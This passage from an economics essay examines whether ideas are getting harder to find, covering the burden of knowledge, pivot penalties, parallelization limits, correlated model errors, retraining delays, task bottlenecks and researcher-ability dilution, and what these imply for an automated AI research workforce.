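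Physics is an exception to the rise in age. Between 1900 and the late 1920s, when quantum mechanics overturned much of the older theory, physicists received their doctorates and made their great discoveries at younger ages. Paul Dirac was 26 when he made a major contribution. After physicists had established the new theory, both ages began rising again. Jones found no similar dip in chemistry or medicine, which had no comparable revolution. The burden of knowledge would predict this pattern if a revolution temporarily reduced how much a newcomer had to know.

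Jones estimates that the late starts reduced a great innovator's lifetime potential by 30%. He compares this with a rough calculation that a typical research worker in 2000 contributed only 30% as much to productivity growth as one in 1900, and concludes that late starts explain nearly half of the fall. But these losses multiply, so late starts would leave output at 70% of its old level, and other causes would have to reduce what remained by 57% to reach 30%. The calculation also assumes that ordinary researchers lost as much of their careers as Nobel winners did.

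### The penalty for changing fields

Narrow training should make it harder for researchers to move to a new area. Ryan Hill, Benjamin Jones and colleagues tested this in "The Pivot Penalty in Research" (*Nature*, 2025). They measured how far each new paper departed from its authors' earlier work, on a scale from 0 (very similar sources) to 1 (territory completely new to the authors, though not necessarily to science). They then compared the size of the move with the paper's later impact.

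Jones reported in his San Francisco Fed talk that papers had less impact the further their authors moved from their previous research. This penalty existed in the 1970s, and was steeper in the 1990s and steeper again in the 2010s. Patents showed the same pattern. Jones's explanation is that people can judge which ingredients are worth combining only in areas they know well, and each person knows a shrinking share of all areas.

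*Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous review of an earlier version of the paper, praised the data but suggested that the timing of rewards and changes in journals' preferences might also explain part of the penalty. If work by outsiders takes longer to win recognition, for example, early citation counts will understate its quality. The review also questioned the choice to measure distance with journals instead of fields.

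Other studies also find that specialists receive more citations. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* followed the same researchers over time and found that a one-standard-deviation increase in specialisation was associated with 25.7% more impact per paper. The advantage was smaller for experienced researchers and for those who published a lot.

But it is less clear that scientists are becoming narrower. In *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2019) studied 3,420 physicists who had each published at least 50 papers in American Physical Society journals. They linked each physicist's papers when they shared a reference, and treated each dense cluster of linked papers as a topic. Most physicists had only a few main topics, but physicists in recent decades switched between theirs more often than earlier physicists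 had.

This does not directly contradict Jones's finding about inventors. Moving between topics in physics may be a smaller step than moving to a new technological field, and the physicists could rely on co-authors, whereas Jones looked at people working alone. But it does show that the trend depends on how finely one divides knowledge. Zeng and colleagues also found that frequent switchers had fewer citations per paper at every stage of their careers. They suggest that switching may weaken a scientist's reputation as a leader in one area. If so, even someone who had fully mastered the new field could face a pivot penalty.

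### Does more knowledge have to mean more learning?

New knowledge sometimes replaces old knowledge. Renaissance astronomers had to master Ptolemy's system of circles moving on circles around the Earth. After Copernicus put the Sun at the centre and Kepler replaced the circles with ellipses, later astronomers could ignore most of Ptolemy's system. If science often advanced this way, each generation of students would not have to learn more than the last.

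In Jones's model, the depth of knowledge can fall as technology advances. The young quantum physicists suggest that it sometimes does, but the steady rise in age elsewhere suggests that this is rare. New theories also often replace old ones only in part. Physics students still learn Newton's mechanics before Einstein's, because it remains accurate for most everyday purposes. And whoever replaces a theory usually has to know the old one well, so only later generations have less to learn.

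Tools can also spare researchers from learning what the toolmakers had to learn. A programmer can write software without knowing how to make a processor, and an economist can use a statistics package to do a calculation in seconds that would take a lifetime by hand. But tools don't seem to have fully offset the growth of knowledge, because inventors were training for longer while also becoming more specialized. Jones's patent data end in 1999, so the internet and later software may have changed this since.

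Good tools raise a more serious difficulty for the theory, because they might let narrow specialists be just as productive as the generalists of the past. In the equation β = d + m·s, that would mean a very small m. Jones's six predictions can't rule this out, because they concern how long people study, how narrow they become and how often they need partners, and would hold for any positive m. The pivot penalty can't rule it out either. It suggests that people do worse outside their own area, but it doesn't measure how much faster a field would progress if its researchers knew several areas well.

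Institutions might have caused some of the trends. Committees that prefer to fund established scientists will delay the careers of young ones, and universities with more applicants than posts can demand extra years of training to choose between the applicants. Jones replies that great economists also made their discoveries later, although they needed few large grants. Patent teams grew whether the patents were owned by companies, governments or individuals. An institutional explanation would also have to explain why physicists started younger during the quantum revolution.

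He also doubts that people study longer simply because they live longer. An American who reached age ten in 1900 could already expect to live past 60, and great discoveries after that age are uncommon.

Given these replies, institutions are unlikely to explain the whole delay, but they could still explain part of it, especially in university science. The distinction may not matter much for AI researchers. An AI system doesn't need to spend years building a reputation before anyone will fund it, so institutional delays would also be human limits and not a property of the ideas.

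### Telling the burden of knowledge from depletion

A fall in progress per researcher fits both theories, as Jones acknowledges. So does a growing research workforce that produces only steady economic growth.

The evidence about people's careers is more useful, and it favours the view that a burden of knowledge exists. Depletion gives no particular reason for drug inventors to work in larger teams than toy inventors while starting at the same age, or for physicists to have become younger during a scientific revolution. It also does not predict a growing penalty for entering an unfamiliar field. If anything, researchers whose own field was running out of ideas should have had more to gain by leaving it.

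They are not evidence against depletion, though. Researchers could be training for longer and joining larger teams when the best ideas are also gone. In the model, the career evidence bears mainly on s, while depletion appears in d, and s and d can vary independently. Ability dilution could also lower output per researcher.

A better test would use a researcher whose knowledge stayed the same while the field advanced. People cannot work for centuries without learning or ageing, but AI researchers come closer to meeting this condition. Developers could run copies of the same AI system on successive problems in a field, giving each copy all the earlier results it needed. If later advances took more work, longer training could not explain it, so the difficulty would have to come from the remaining ideas or from the AI system's limits.

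### Why AI researchers might escape

If reaching the frontier of science takes one year longer than it used to, each generation of a million human researchers loses a million years of research. An AI developer has to train a model on the additional knowledge only once, and can then run a million copies that all start with it. Training may be expensive, but its cost does not rise with the number of copies, and it does not shorten any copy's career.

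Copying solves the problem of time, but AI's breadth of knowledge may be a larger advantage. Jones (2025) writes in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that AI's ability to bring together wide-ranging knowledge might allow it "to overcome human creative limits." In his 2026 talk, he compared research to a long hallway of closed doors. Human experts mostly try the doors near their own, because they cannot judge what might lie behind the others. A language model is trained on text about the whole hallway, so it can combine ingredients from biochemistry and electronics that few people would know how to combine. Such a system would cover all of Jones's circle of knowledge and would never need a teammate to supply missing expertise.

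Greater breadth alone would give AI researchers a one-time gain and leave the difficulty exponent unchanged. In the earlier example, d is 0.8 and the burden of knowledge adds 0.4, so β is 1.2. If AI researchers were three times as broad as people but became narrower just as quickly, they would each have about 2.4 times as many ideas, and β would remain 1.2. If their breadth kept pace with the growth of knowledge, s would be 0 and β would fall to 0.8, which in that example is low enough for a self-improving workforce to speed up.

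To keep s near 0, AI researchers would have to keep absorbing new knowledge as fast as the world produces it. This is plausible because developers can build larger models and train them on more material, whereas human brains cannot grow to keep up. But a model trained on material from every field is not necessarily an expert in all of them.

Jones's examples of AI discovery do not establish that the discoveries came from breadth. GNoME, a Google DeepMind system, proposed about ten times as many stable materials as were previously known. AlphaFold, from the same company, predicts the shapes of proteins. Both searched far more possibilities than people could, but each worked within one specialised area, as Jones pointed out. They are better evidence for fast, well-guided search than for combining distant fields.

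The argument from breadth depends more on general-purpose language models, and Jones was more cautious about these. In the talk, he said that they make mistakes, which are hardest to notice when the answer lies outside the user's expertise. So if a human must check an AI system's work, the burden of knowledge returns. This matters less when a computer can check the answer, as with a formal mathematical proof. Jones also expects tasks that AI cannot do, such as some experiments, to hold back research however creative the AI is.

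Scientists who use AI have not so far become more adventurous in their choice of subject. *Risky Business*, an article from the Foundational Questions Institute (FQxI), describes a January 2026 study in *Nature* in which James Evans and colleagues examined 41 million papers. Scientists who used AI published more than three times as many papers as those who did not, but the tools favoured established fields over new ideas. However, people were still choosing the questions, and they had careers to protect. The article also quotes a complaint that junior scientists have incentives that conflict with scientific rigour. An AI researcher free to choose its own questions might make more use of its broad knowledge, or it might return to the subjects it had read most about.

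## The view that AI researchers have limits of their own

AI researchers would not need decades of schooling, but a million of them might still achieve much less than one would expect from their number. They could duplicate each other's work or share the same mistaken hunches. Developers need months to train each new model, and some research tasks may still require people. Any of these limits could lower progress per AI researcher. An economist who counted AI researchers the way Bloom and colleagues counted human ones might then conclude that ideas were getting harder to find, even if good ideas were as plentiful as before.

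### Dividing the work

A shoe factory with twice the workers, machines and land can make at least twice as many shoes, because it can do the same thing twice. Doubling the number of researchers doesn't guarantee twice the progress, because a second copy of a discovery is worth almost nothing. The economist Phil Trammell (2026) concludes in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that extra researchers help only as far as they can divide a problem into different tasks, work on them at the same time and combine the results.

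The idea production function has no such limit, because each doubling of research effort speeds up progress by the same proportion. If λ is 0.75, a workforce a million times larger makes progress about 32,000 times faster.

Trammell finds this implausible, and gives the example of a factory that makes robots. Today's engineers will not double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, no matter how many join the staff, because they have to think of improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology. He proposes that useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the means of dividing, coordinating and recombining their work.

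He thinks these means have usually grown fast enough, so a shortage of researchers has mattered more. That could change if the number of AI researchers grew very quickly. More computers would let them run more experiments at once, but some calculations in each experiment can't start until earlier ones finish. The researchers would also have to plan their work so it didn't overlap, and learn from one another's results. They couldn't test every possible setting of a model instead, because one with ten trillion parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) settings even if each parameter could only be 0 or 1.

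*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests a more gradual version of this limit. A growing AI workforce might start with the tasks that are easiest to divide, which would leave AIs added later with tasks that are harder to divide. In that case, λ would fall as the workforce grew.

Trammell distinguishes three long-run cases, based on how fast the ceiling on useful effort rises. If it rises at least as fast as the workforce, the ceiling makes no difference, and progress still accelerates whenever r is above 1. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than research gets harder, progress accelerates less sharply. If it rises only fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of research, automation may raise the growth rate, but the rate then stays constant.

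These cases diverge a great deal over time. Suppose that β is 0.8 and λ is 1, so r is 1.25. Each doubling of the technology then requires about 1.74 times as much work as the last, while the number of AI researchers doubles. If the first doubling takes 12 months and the ceiling already limits useful effort, later doublings take this long:

| Growth in useful effort with each doubling of the technology | Second doubling | Tenth doubling |
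|---|---|---|
| 2-fold, like the workforce | 10.4 months | 3.4 months |
| 1.87-fold | 11.2 months | 6.4 months |
| 1.74-fold | 12 months | 12 months |
| None | 21 months | 147 years |

The first three rows correspond to Trammell's cases, and the last shows what would happen if the ceiling never rose. All four have the same r, so a historical estimate of r above 1 doesn't show which of them to expect. An estimate below 1 is more conclusive, because progress would not accelerate in Trammell's model either.

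AI researchers might begin with a much higher ceiling than people. New copies can start with the same knowledge and notes, and share code and experiment logs, without years of education or onboarding. Trammell expects this could produce a large one-time gain. A ceiling ten times higher, with enough researchers to reach it, would make every doubling in the table ten times faster. But if the ceiling then stopped rising, each doubling would still take 1.74 times as long as the one before.

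Raising the ceiling is itself a research problem, and little is known about how quickly AI researchers could solve it. Trammell proposes an experiment in which larger and larger groups of AI agents work for the same length of time on the same problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficient to train. The experimenters would look for the group size at which additional agents mostly repeat or obstruct each other's work, then measure how much that size changes with better coordination tools.

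Since every group would start from the same technology, the experiment would largely separate the effect of parallel effort, λ, from the growing difficulty of ideas, β. A larger group would still get further in the time available and so run into harder problems. A shorter time limit would reduce this difference, but it might end the experiment before the groups had benefited from coordinating.

### Copies that think alike

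In Kortum's model, every researcher draws ideas independently, so a thousand researchers explore a thousand possibilities, but a thousand copies of one AI system may keep trying the same few ideas. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how much copies of a model gain from pooling their answers. They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 openly available models to 529 questions that called for rough numerical estimates. If the copies' errors had been independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, they would mostly have cancelled out, and averaging 30 answers would have reduced the error by 74–79%. For the median model, averaging reduced the error by 1.7%.

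The copies did so badly because about 91% of the variation in their errors came from the model's average error on each question, which every copy shared. A standard formula converts such a correlation, ρ, into the number of independent answers that N correlated answers are worth:

independent answers = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

When N is 30 and ρ is 0.906, the team's 30 answers are worth about 1.1 independent answers. Errors from different models had a correlation of 0.591, so 30 answers from 30 different models would be worth about 1.7.

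Discussion did not help much either. After three rounds of debate, the copies' answers were 93% less spread out, but the error they shared had barely changed. Making the models' answers more random changed the team's error by about 1% at most. Teams of five different but similarly accurate models had 6.6% less error than teams of copies, although no mixed team beat the most accurate single model.

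These models were small, with at most 72 billion parameters, and some of the shared error may have come from misleading questions. Research also differs from averaging estimates, because one copy's unusual idea can be enough if the others can recognise that it is right. Shared errors should therefore matter less in mathematics, where a computer can check a formal proof, than in fields where researchers must spend years on a direction before they know whether it was good.

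Using models from different companies may help less than one would hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one dataset, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

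AI researchers that share the same habits could also make a field seem to have run out of ideas when it hasn't. If copies of a model keep looking in the same places, they will eventually exhaust those places and slow down, even though good ideas remain elsewhere. A differently trained model might then make rapid progress in the same field. One would therefore want to try several AI systems that search in different ways before concluding that the ideas have run out.

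Trammell thinks that AI teams could eventually become more diverse than human ones, because neural networks are far easier to change than brains. Developers might, for instance, train some copies to favour unfashionable theories, or let copies keep learning from different experiences. The experiments by Fortuna and Bertalanič provide little evidence about this possibility, because debate and added randomness don't change a model's training. But the more differently developers train their AI researchers, the less they benefit from training one model and copying it.

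### What it costs AI researchers to learn

That benefit is large. Suppose, for illustration, that training a model costs $1 billion and educating a human researcher costs $200,000. Training the model is then cheaper per researcher once a developer runs more than 5,000 copies, and with a million copies it costs only $1,000 each. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, once AI reaches expert level in AI research at roughly today's running costs.

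The developer would have to replace the model far more often than a university replaces a professor. Two new models a year for 30 years would cost $60,000 per copy in this example, which is still less than one human education. Training 100 different models to make the workforce more diverse would cost $100,000 per copy for each generation, and most of the advantage would disappear after two generations.

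Developers can spread the cost of training over many copies of a model, but not the time it takes. Chan and colleagues note that a training run can last three months or more. The old model can keep working, but research that uses the new one has to wait. If AI researchers made a field move ten times faster, three months would bring as much new knowledge as 30 months did before, so the same delay would leave the model much further behind the field.

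Models also have a knowledge cutoff, the date at which their training material ends. A copy can learn about later results by reading them as it works, which takes seconds or minutes rather than years. But reading does not normally change the underlying model, so a new session has to start again from the papers or from notes. A million copies may therefore read the same material many times over, although developers can reduce the work by giving them the same prepared summary.

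This is a small version of the burden of knowledge. How much a copy has to read depends only on what its field has discovered since the cutoff, and the next training run can absorb the backlog. The burden will keep growing only if discoveries accumulate faster than developers can retrain their models or improve how copies take in new material. A model that could keep learning permanently while it worked would avoid much of the problem.

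Developers can already make some improvements without training a new model from scratch, either by training an existing model further or by finding more efficient methods that shorten the next run. Forethought's rough research note *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers how much retraining would slow a period of accelerating AI progress. In its spreadsheet model, the period lasts about three times as long if the first training run takes 100 days, and about twice as long if it takes 30. So retraining causes a serious delay in this model but does not prevent the acceleration.

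In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) reaches a related conclusion mathematically. He uses "generation time" to mean the time it takes for an AI system to help produce a better one. Progress can become infinitely fast at some finite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough, which he considers highly unlikely.

In an earlier example, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency took three-quarters as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings fitted into 48 months. A minimum generation time would prevent this. If every doubling required a newly trained model, and training always took at least three months, the limit would take effect at the sixth doubling. After that, efficiency would double every three months, which is still a 16-fold increase each year. Ord points out that growth could keep accelerating if each generation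 brought a larger improvement than the one before.

AI researchers may also run short of training data. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet data is on track to grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace of AI progress after 2028. Developers also pay human experts for demonstrations, but people can't demonstrate better-than-human research. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* concludes that AI systems would have to produce better training data themselves, and that this would slow progress but not stop it. Systems can already learn by trial and error in mathematics and programming, where computers can check their attempts quickly, but checking an answer in biology may require a slow experiment.

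### Tasks that AI cannot do

Benjamin Jones said in his San Francisco Fed talk that choosing a promising protein or material is often only the beginning of a research project. Someone still has to make it, test it and turn it into something useful. If AI can do only some of this work, the rest will limit how much AI can speed up the whole project.

Jones's 2025 paper turns this into a model in which research consists of many tasks, and people or machines do each one. In the notation used so far, and leaving out a constant, its central equation is:

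dA/dt = A^(1−β) · (average of x^θ)^(1/θ)

Here x is the output at each task, and θ describes how well strength at one task makes up for weakness at another. If θ is 1, the second part of the equation is an ordinary average. If θ is −1, it is a harmonic mean, which depends mostly on the lowest values. Suppose research consists of two equally important tasks, each with an output of 1. If output at one rises to a million, the ordinary average rises to about 500,000, but the harmonic mean only to about 2.

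In the paper's main numerical case, θ is −1 and a laboratory spends a third of its budget on machines and two-thirds on people. If the machines become infinitely good at the tasks they already do, research becomes 2.25 times as fast. To see why, imagine that the laboratory does its tasks one after another. The machine tasks take a third of the time, so removing them makes the project 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory can also move the money it spent on machines to the human tasks, which speeds them up by another factor of 1.5.

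Most of this gain comes well before infinite intelligence. Machines that are 100 times better at their tasks make research 2.04 times as fast, and machines 10,000 times better make it only 2.23 times as fast. Laboratories also need microscopes and buildings, so AI may be able to replace only half of the machine tasks. In that case, infinite intelligence makes research just 1.44 times as fast.

AI can have a far larger effect by taking over work that people do now. If AI is infinitely good at every machine task, including the ones it takes over, Jones's formula gives these upper limits:

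| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | Maximum speed-up for the same budget |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |
| 99% | 22,500 times |

Each time AI halves the work that only people can do, the maximum speed-up quadruples. But if the remaining human tasks stay the same, greater intelligence brings only a one-time gain and leaves β unchanged.

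The strength of this argument depends on θ. Jones cites his earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which examined hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found a θ of about −1 in the median field. But that study looked at differences between the people on a team, and machines may not combine with people in the same way. His other evidence comes from history. Computers have made economists' calculations vastly faster, but economics has not advanced at nearly that rate. Economists may eventually find better ways to use fast calculation, but any such reorganisation has evidently not removed the other bottlenecks so far.

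Jones expects the effect of AI to vary between fields. Thinking makes up nearly all the work in pure mathematics and software design, so very capable AI could speed them up enormously. Drug development and particle physics depend much more on experiments.

AI research is closer to software design, but it has bottlenecks too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI might cause a "growth spurt" that soon ends. Suppose training a model involves two equally costly processes, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Even if they make that process free, the total cost falls only by half, and progress then stalls until they can improve the other. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, which would include making a model run faster but perhaps not designing a new kind of model.

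The bottleneck would be less of a problem if AI kept taking over the remaining tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies a similar task model to AI research. This model avoids an odd implication of the standard equation, that enough first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Cheaper copies of an AI help only with tasks that AI can already do, so progress accelerates indefinitely only if AI both becomes more efficient and takes over new tasks fast enough.

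Tadepalli measures each condition by a return that, like r, has to exceed 1. The central estimate is 3.45 for taking over new tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, though both could plausibly be below 1. In simulations that allow for this uncertainty, progress accelerates indefinitely in 49% of cases. Efficiency is the weaker condition in 80% of them, which suggests that tasks reserved for people may not be the main obstacle in AI research. But the estimate for new tasks assumes that the tasks AI can't yet do are mostly ones that take people longer. If some of them differ in kind, such as judging which questions are worth asking, AI may take much longer to replace the last human researchers.

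## How much of the decline comes from researchers and how much from ideas

Economists who measure research effort by counting researchers treat a researcher today as equal to one in 1960. If researchers have become less able since then, or understand a smaller share of their field, part of the measured decline in research productivity comes from those changes rather than from ideas getting harder to find.

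### How human limits get into the estimates

Effective research effort, E in the idea production function, is the number of researchers, N, multiplied by how effective each one is on average, q:

growth rate of A = A^(−β) · (N · q)^λ

Suppose that q falls as the technology advances, in proportion to A^(−k). The burden of knowledge would have this effect. Replacing q with A^(−k) gives:

growth rate of A = A^(−(β + λk)) · N^λ

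Someone who can observe only the technology and the number of researchers will therefore measure a difficulty exponent of β + λk, although the ideas account for only β of it. The measured r is λ/(β + λk), and turning this upside down separates the two causes:

1/(measured r) = β/λ + k

If AI researchers stay equally effective as the technology advances, k drops out for them:

1/(r for AI researchers) = 1/(measured r) − k

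With a measured r of 1.4 and a k of 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.71 − 0.2, or 0.51, so r for AI researchers is about 1.9. In the toy model where each doubling of efficiency also doubles the AI workforce, suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. The fifth then takes about five and a half months if r is 1.4 and about three if r is 1.9. A k of 0.2 changes whether progress speeds up or slows down only when the measured r is between 0.83 and 1.

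Effectiveness might instead fall as the number of researchers grows, in proportion to N^(−d), because a growing field hires less able people. (Here d stands for dilution, and not for the difficulty of ideas as it did in Benjamin Jones's model.) The equation then becomes:

growth rate of A = A^(−β) · N^(λ(1−d))

This time β is correct, but the parallel-effort exponent looks smaller than it is. The r for AI researchers is the measured r divided by 1 − d. With a d of 0.25, a measured r of 1.4 again becomes about 1.9. These values of k and d are illustrations, not estimates.

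The two corrections agree because they can describe the same facts. Suppose that each year a technology improves by 28%, the number of researchers grows by 20%, and each researcher becomes 5% less effective. Using the number of researchers gives an r of 28/20, or 1.4. But effective effort grows by only 15%, so the true r is 28/15, or about 1.9. Describing the 5% fall with a d of 0.25 or a k of 0.18 gives the same answer. Correcting r therefore requires knowing how fast researchers have become less effective, but not why. Applying both corrections to the same fall would count it twice.

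The cause of the decline matters for how research responds to a sudden increase in effort. If dilution has made a λ of 1 look like 0.75, a thousandfold increase in AI researchers would speed up progress a thousandfold, rather than the 178-fold calculated from the measured λ.

A human limit that never gets worse has no effect on r. People sleep, take holidays and work on one thing at a time, but they always have, so AI researchers without these limits would bring only a one-time gain.

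AI researchers may also become less effective as a field advances, for instance because they have more to read between training runs. In that case, one should subtract only the difference between the human k and the AI k.

### Have researchers become less able?

The share of American workers who do research has more than doubled since 1960. If the most able candidates tend to become researchers first, this expansion should lower their average ability. In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by 52.6% between 1960 and 2021. In an earlier version, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) estimated a 48.9% fall between 1960 and 2017.

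Nobody recorded the ability of researchers in 1960, so Ekerdt and Wu infer it from pay. They use a Roy model, in which people choose the work that suits them best. Each person first decides whether to go to college, and each graduate then decides whether to do research or something else. People differ in how much they gain from college in any graduate job, in their ability at research, and in their ability at other graduate work. The distribution of these abilities in the population stays the same over time, but changes in pay and in the cost of college alter who becomes a researcher.

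How an expansion of the research workforce affects average ability depends on the people at the margin, who would have chosen other work if research had paid slightly less. If they are less able than the average researcher, hiring more people like them lowers the average.

Ekerdt and Wu use the National Survey of College Graduates and count scientists, engineers and people in related jobs as researchers if they mainly do research or development. Part of the survey followed the same graduates between 2010 and 2015. After adjusting for gender, race and Hispanic origin, they found that researchers who left research earned 5.2% less than those who stayed, while other graduates who moved into research earned 13.4% more than those who did not. People near the border between research and other work were therefore weaker than the average researcher but stronger than the average graduate outside research.

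The share of graduates who became researchers fell from 5.6% in 1960 to about 3.7% in 2017, which on its own slightly raised researchers' average ability. The number of researchers still grew because graduates went from about 10% of the labour force to 37%. Nearly all of the estimated fall in ability comes from this expansion of college education. The fall would have been severe if research had instead grown by taking a larger share of graduates.

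Ekerdt and Wu measure the effect of that expansion by the spread of graduates' earnings, which should have widened if the additional graduates were much less able than the earlier ones. It did widen. Among researchers, the variance of log earnings, a standard measure of inequality, roughly doubled between 1960 and 2017.

The weakest point in the method is that it attributes the whole increase in pay inequality to changes in who became a graduate or a researcher. Pay can become more unequal for many other reasons. Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge the assumption and point out that the error could go either way, because other influences might have narrowed the pay gaps. Resampling the data 1,000 times moves their estimate by only a few percentage points, but this checks for sampling error and doesn't test the assumption.

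Several checks support the direction of the result. The trend is much the same among researchers aged 35 and under, which suggests that the gaps did not widen only because older researchers earn more from past successes. Two American surveys that followed young people from 1979 and from 1997 recorded their scores on a military aptitude test. Scientists and engineers in the later group had lower and more varied scores, while other workers' scores showed no such change. A study that Ekerdt and Wu cite found that the average IQ of new PhD students in Denmark dropped substantially after the country expanded its PhD programmes in 2002.

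Patents show a similar trend but are harder to interpret. Inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s earned about 42% fewer citations for their early patents than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year, the technology and the number of co-inventors. Ekerdt and Wu warn that the later inventors may have had less experience, or gained less from it because of the burden of knowledge.

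The size of the fall is less certain than its direction. According to the 2024 version, researchers rose from 0.6% to 1.4% of the labour force while their average ability fell by 49%. These figures imply that the research ability supplied per American worker rose by less than 20%, which is remarkably little given that researchers' share of the workforce more than doubled. Pay may also be a poor guide to the kind of ability that produces discoveries. Even with a lower average, many of the best researchers may still be at work among a larger number of weaker colleagues.

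### What dilution does to the estimated difficulty of ideas

The wage correction that Bloom and colleagues used misses the dilution of research talent when graduates in general become less able, because graduates' pay then falls along with researchers' pay.

Suppose a laboratory spends $1 million on ten researchers who earn $100,000 each. Later it spends $1 million on twenty researchers who are half as able and earn $50,000 each, which is now the average graduate's pay. The laboratory has bought the same amount of research ability both times, but dividing its spending by average pay gives ten researchers and then twenty. As Ekerdt and Wu explain, one should divide by the pay for a fixed level of ability, but calculating that requires first knowing how much ability has changed.

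Their own correction works like the example with 28% growth. They use growth rates of 2.6% a year for the number of researchers and 1.5% for total factor productivity, and set λ to 1. Measuring effort by the number of researchers alone gives a β of 1.72. But average ability fell by about 1.2% a year, so effective effort grew by only 1.4%, which lowers β to 0.93. The newer estimate of a 52.6% fall over 61 years implies almost the same yearly decline and therefore nearly the same correction.

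This raises r from 0.58 to 1.08, just past the threshold at which a self-improving workforce speeds up, but the margin is too small to rely on. The 2024 version also reports that the number of researchers rose sixfold over the 57 years, or 3.1% a year rather than 2.6%. With this faster growth, β falls from 2.1 to about 1.3, and r rises only from 0.5 to about 0.8. Dilution makes a large difference at either growth rate, but it brings the economy-wide r above 1 only at 2.6%.

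Ability dilution is also temporary, because it depends on the share of people who do research, not on their number. If the population and the number of researchers both doubled, the average researcher would be as able as before. Dilution stops once the share stops rising, whereas depletion continues as long as the technology advances. This is why Ekerdt and Wu's correction raises predicted long-run growth. If the population grew by 1% a year, a standard growth model would predict that income per person grows by 0.58% a year without the correction and 1.08% with it.

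The average ability of an AI workforce made up of copies of one model does not fall as the workforce grows, because the millionth copy is as able as the first. An AI developer might still choose to run weaker, cheaper models for some of the work, but a shortage of able researchers would not force it to.

### Duplicated work

A growing workforce can also achieve less per head when people repeat each other's work. If 100 researchers each pick one of 100 promising problems at random, they will cover 63 problems on average, because many will choose the same ones. Doubling the number of researchers raises the average to 87, an increase of only 37%, even though the researchers are no less able and the problems are no harder.

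This loss belongs in λ, the parallel-effort exponent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse) assumes that 100 times the research effort would make progress about 30 times faster, which corresponds to a λ of 0.75. The paper calls this a conservative estimate and cites evidence that λ is above 0.5.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI researchers to lose less than people do. They cite Ekerdt and Wu's 2024 paper for the claim that about half of what looks like duplicated work is ability dilution, which would not affect AI. Closing half of the gap between 0.75 and 1 would raise λ from 0.75 to 0.875, and 100 times the effort would then bring 56 times the speed.

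This is a loose reading of the paper, because Ekerdt and Wu treat dilution as separate from a low λ. Duplicated work depends on the number of researchers, while dilution depends on their share of the labour force. They cut the difficulty exponent roughly in half. The broader point still holds, because anyone who estimates λ from a period when researchers' share was rising may mistake dilution for duplication. But copies of one model would tend to try the same ideas, so they might duplicate more work than people do unless they coordinate better.

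Duplicated work cannot explain why r, the ratio λ/β, is so low for the economy, because allowing for duplication lowers both λ and β. MacAskill and Moorhouse start from a β of 3.1, a later estimate by Bloom and colleagues, and note that it becomes 2.4 when λ is lowered from 1 to 0.75. That changes r only from 0.32 to 0.31.

With a low λ, speeding research up does take more research effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate how much it would take to fit a century of technological progress into a decade. With λ at 0.75, effort would first have to jump 21.5-fold to make progress ten times faster. It would then have to grow by 40% a year, instead of the usual 4%, to keep that pace as ideas got harder to find. Over the decade, effort would rise about 600-fold. With λ at 1 and the same r, the initial jump would be only tenfold, and the total rise would be a little under 300-fold.

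### Whether ideas are harder to find at all

All of these corrections assume that economic growth per researcher measures how easily researchers find ideas. Fort and colleagues challenge this assumption. They found that patents per unit of research input rose at American firms, while the firms' growth, after accounting for their patents, fell. In the first version of their paper, from 2025, they also found little evidence of a general decline in high-quality patents, which makes it harder to attribute the rise to trivial patents.

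Dividing a firm's total growth by its research effort could mislead an economist about how productive its research is. Suppose that output per worker at a typical firm grows by 3% a year, with 1 percentage point coming from the firm's own new ideas and 2 from everything else. If the 2 points later fall to 1 and research effort stays the same, research would look a third less productive, even though the firm's own ideas contribute as much as before.

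If Fort and colleagues are right, the economy may not be short of researchers. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, an essay from the American think tank EIG, makes this point about AI. A huge number of AI researchers is the obvious remedy if falling research productivity is the main constraint on growth, but if the constraint is elsewhere, they could produce many ideas without much effect on growth. An essay in the magazine Asterisk suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell rather than harder to find.

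Defenders of the older view can reply that a patent does not represent a fixed amount of progress. If "high quality" means better than other patents of the same period, the share of high-quality patents could stay constant even if patents represented less progress than before. Growth unrelated to a firm's own patents may also depend on research, because firms learn from one another's ideas. If those ideas have become smaller, each firm would gain less from the others, and the decline would appear in the part of growth that Fort and colleagues set aside.

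Their result is also hard to combine with Ekerdt and Wu's. If the average researcher is half as able as in 1960 but produces more patents per unit of research input, either ideas have become much easier to find or the typical patent now represents a smaller advance. The fall in citations to newer inventors' patents fits the second possibility better, but doesn't settle the question.

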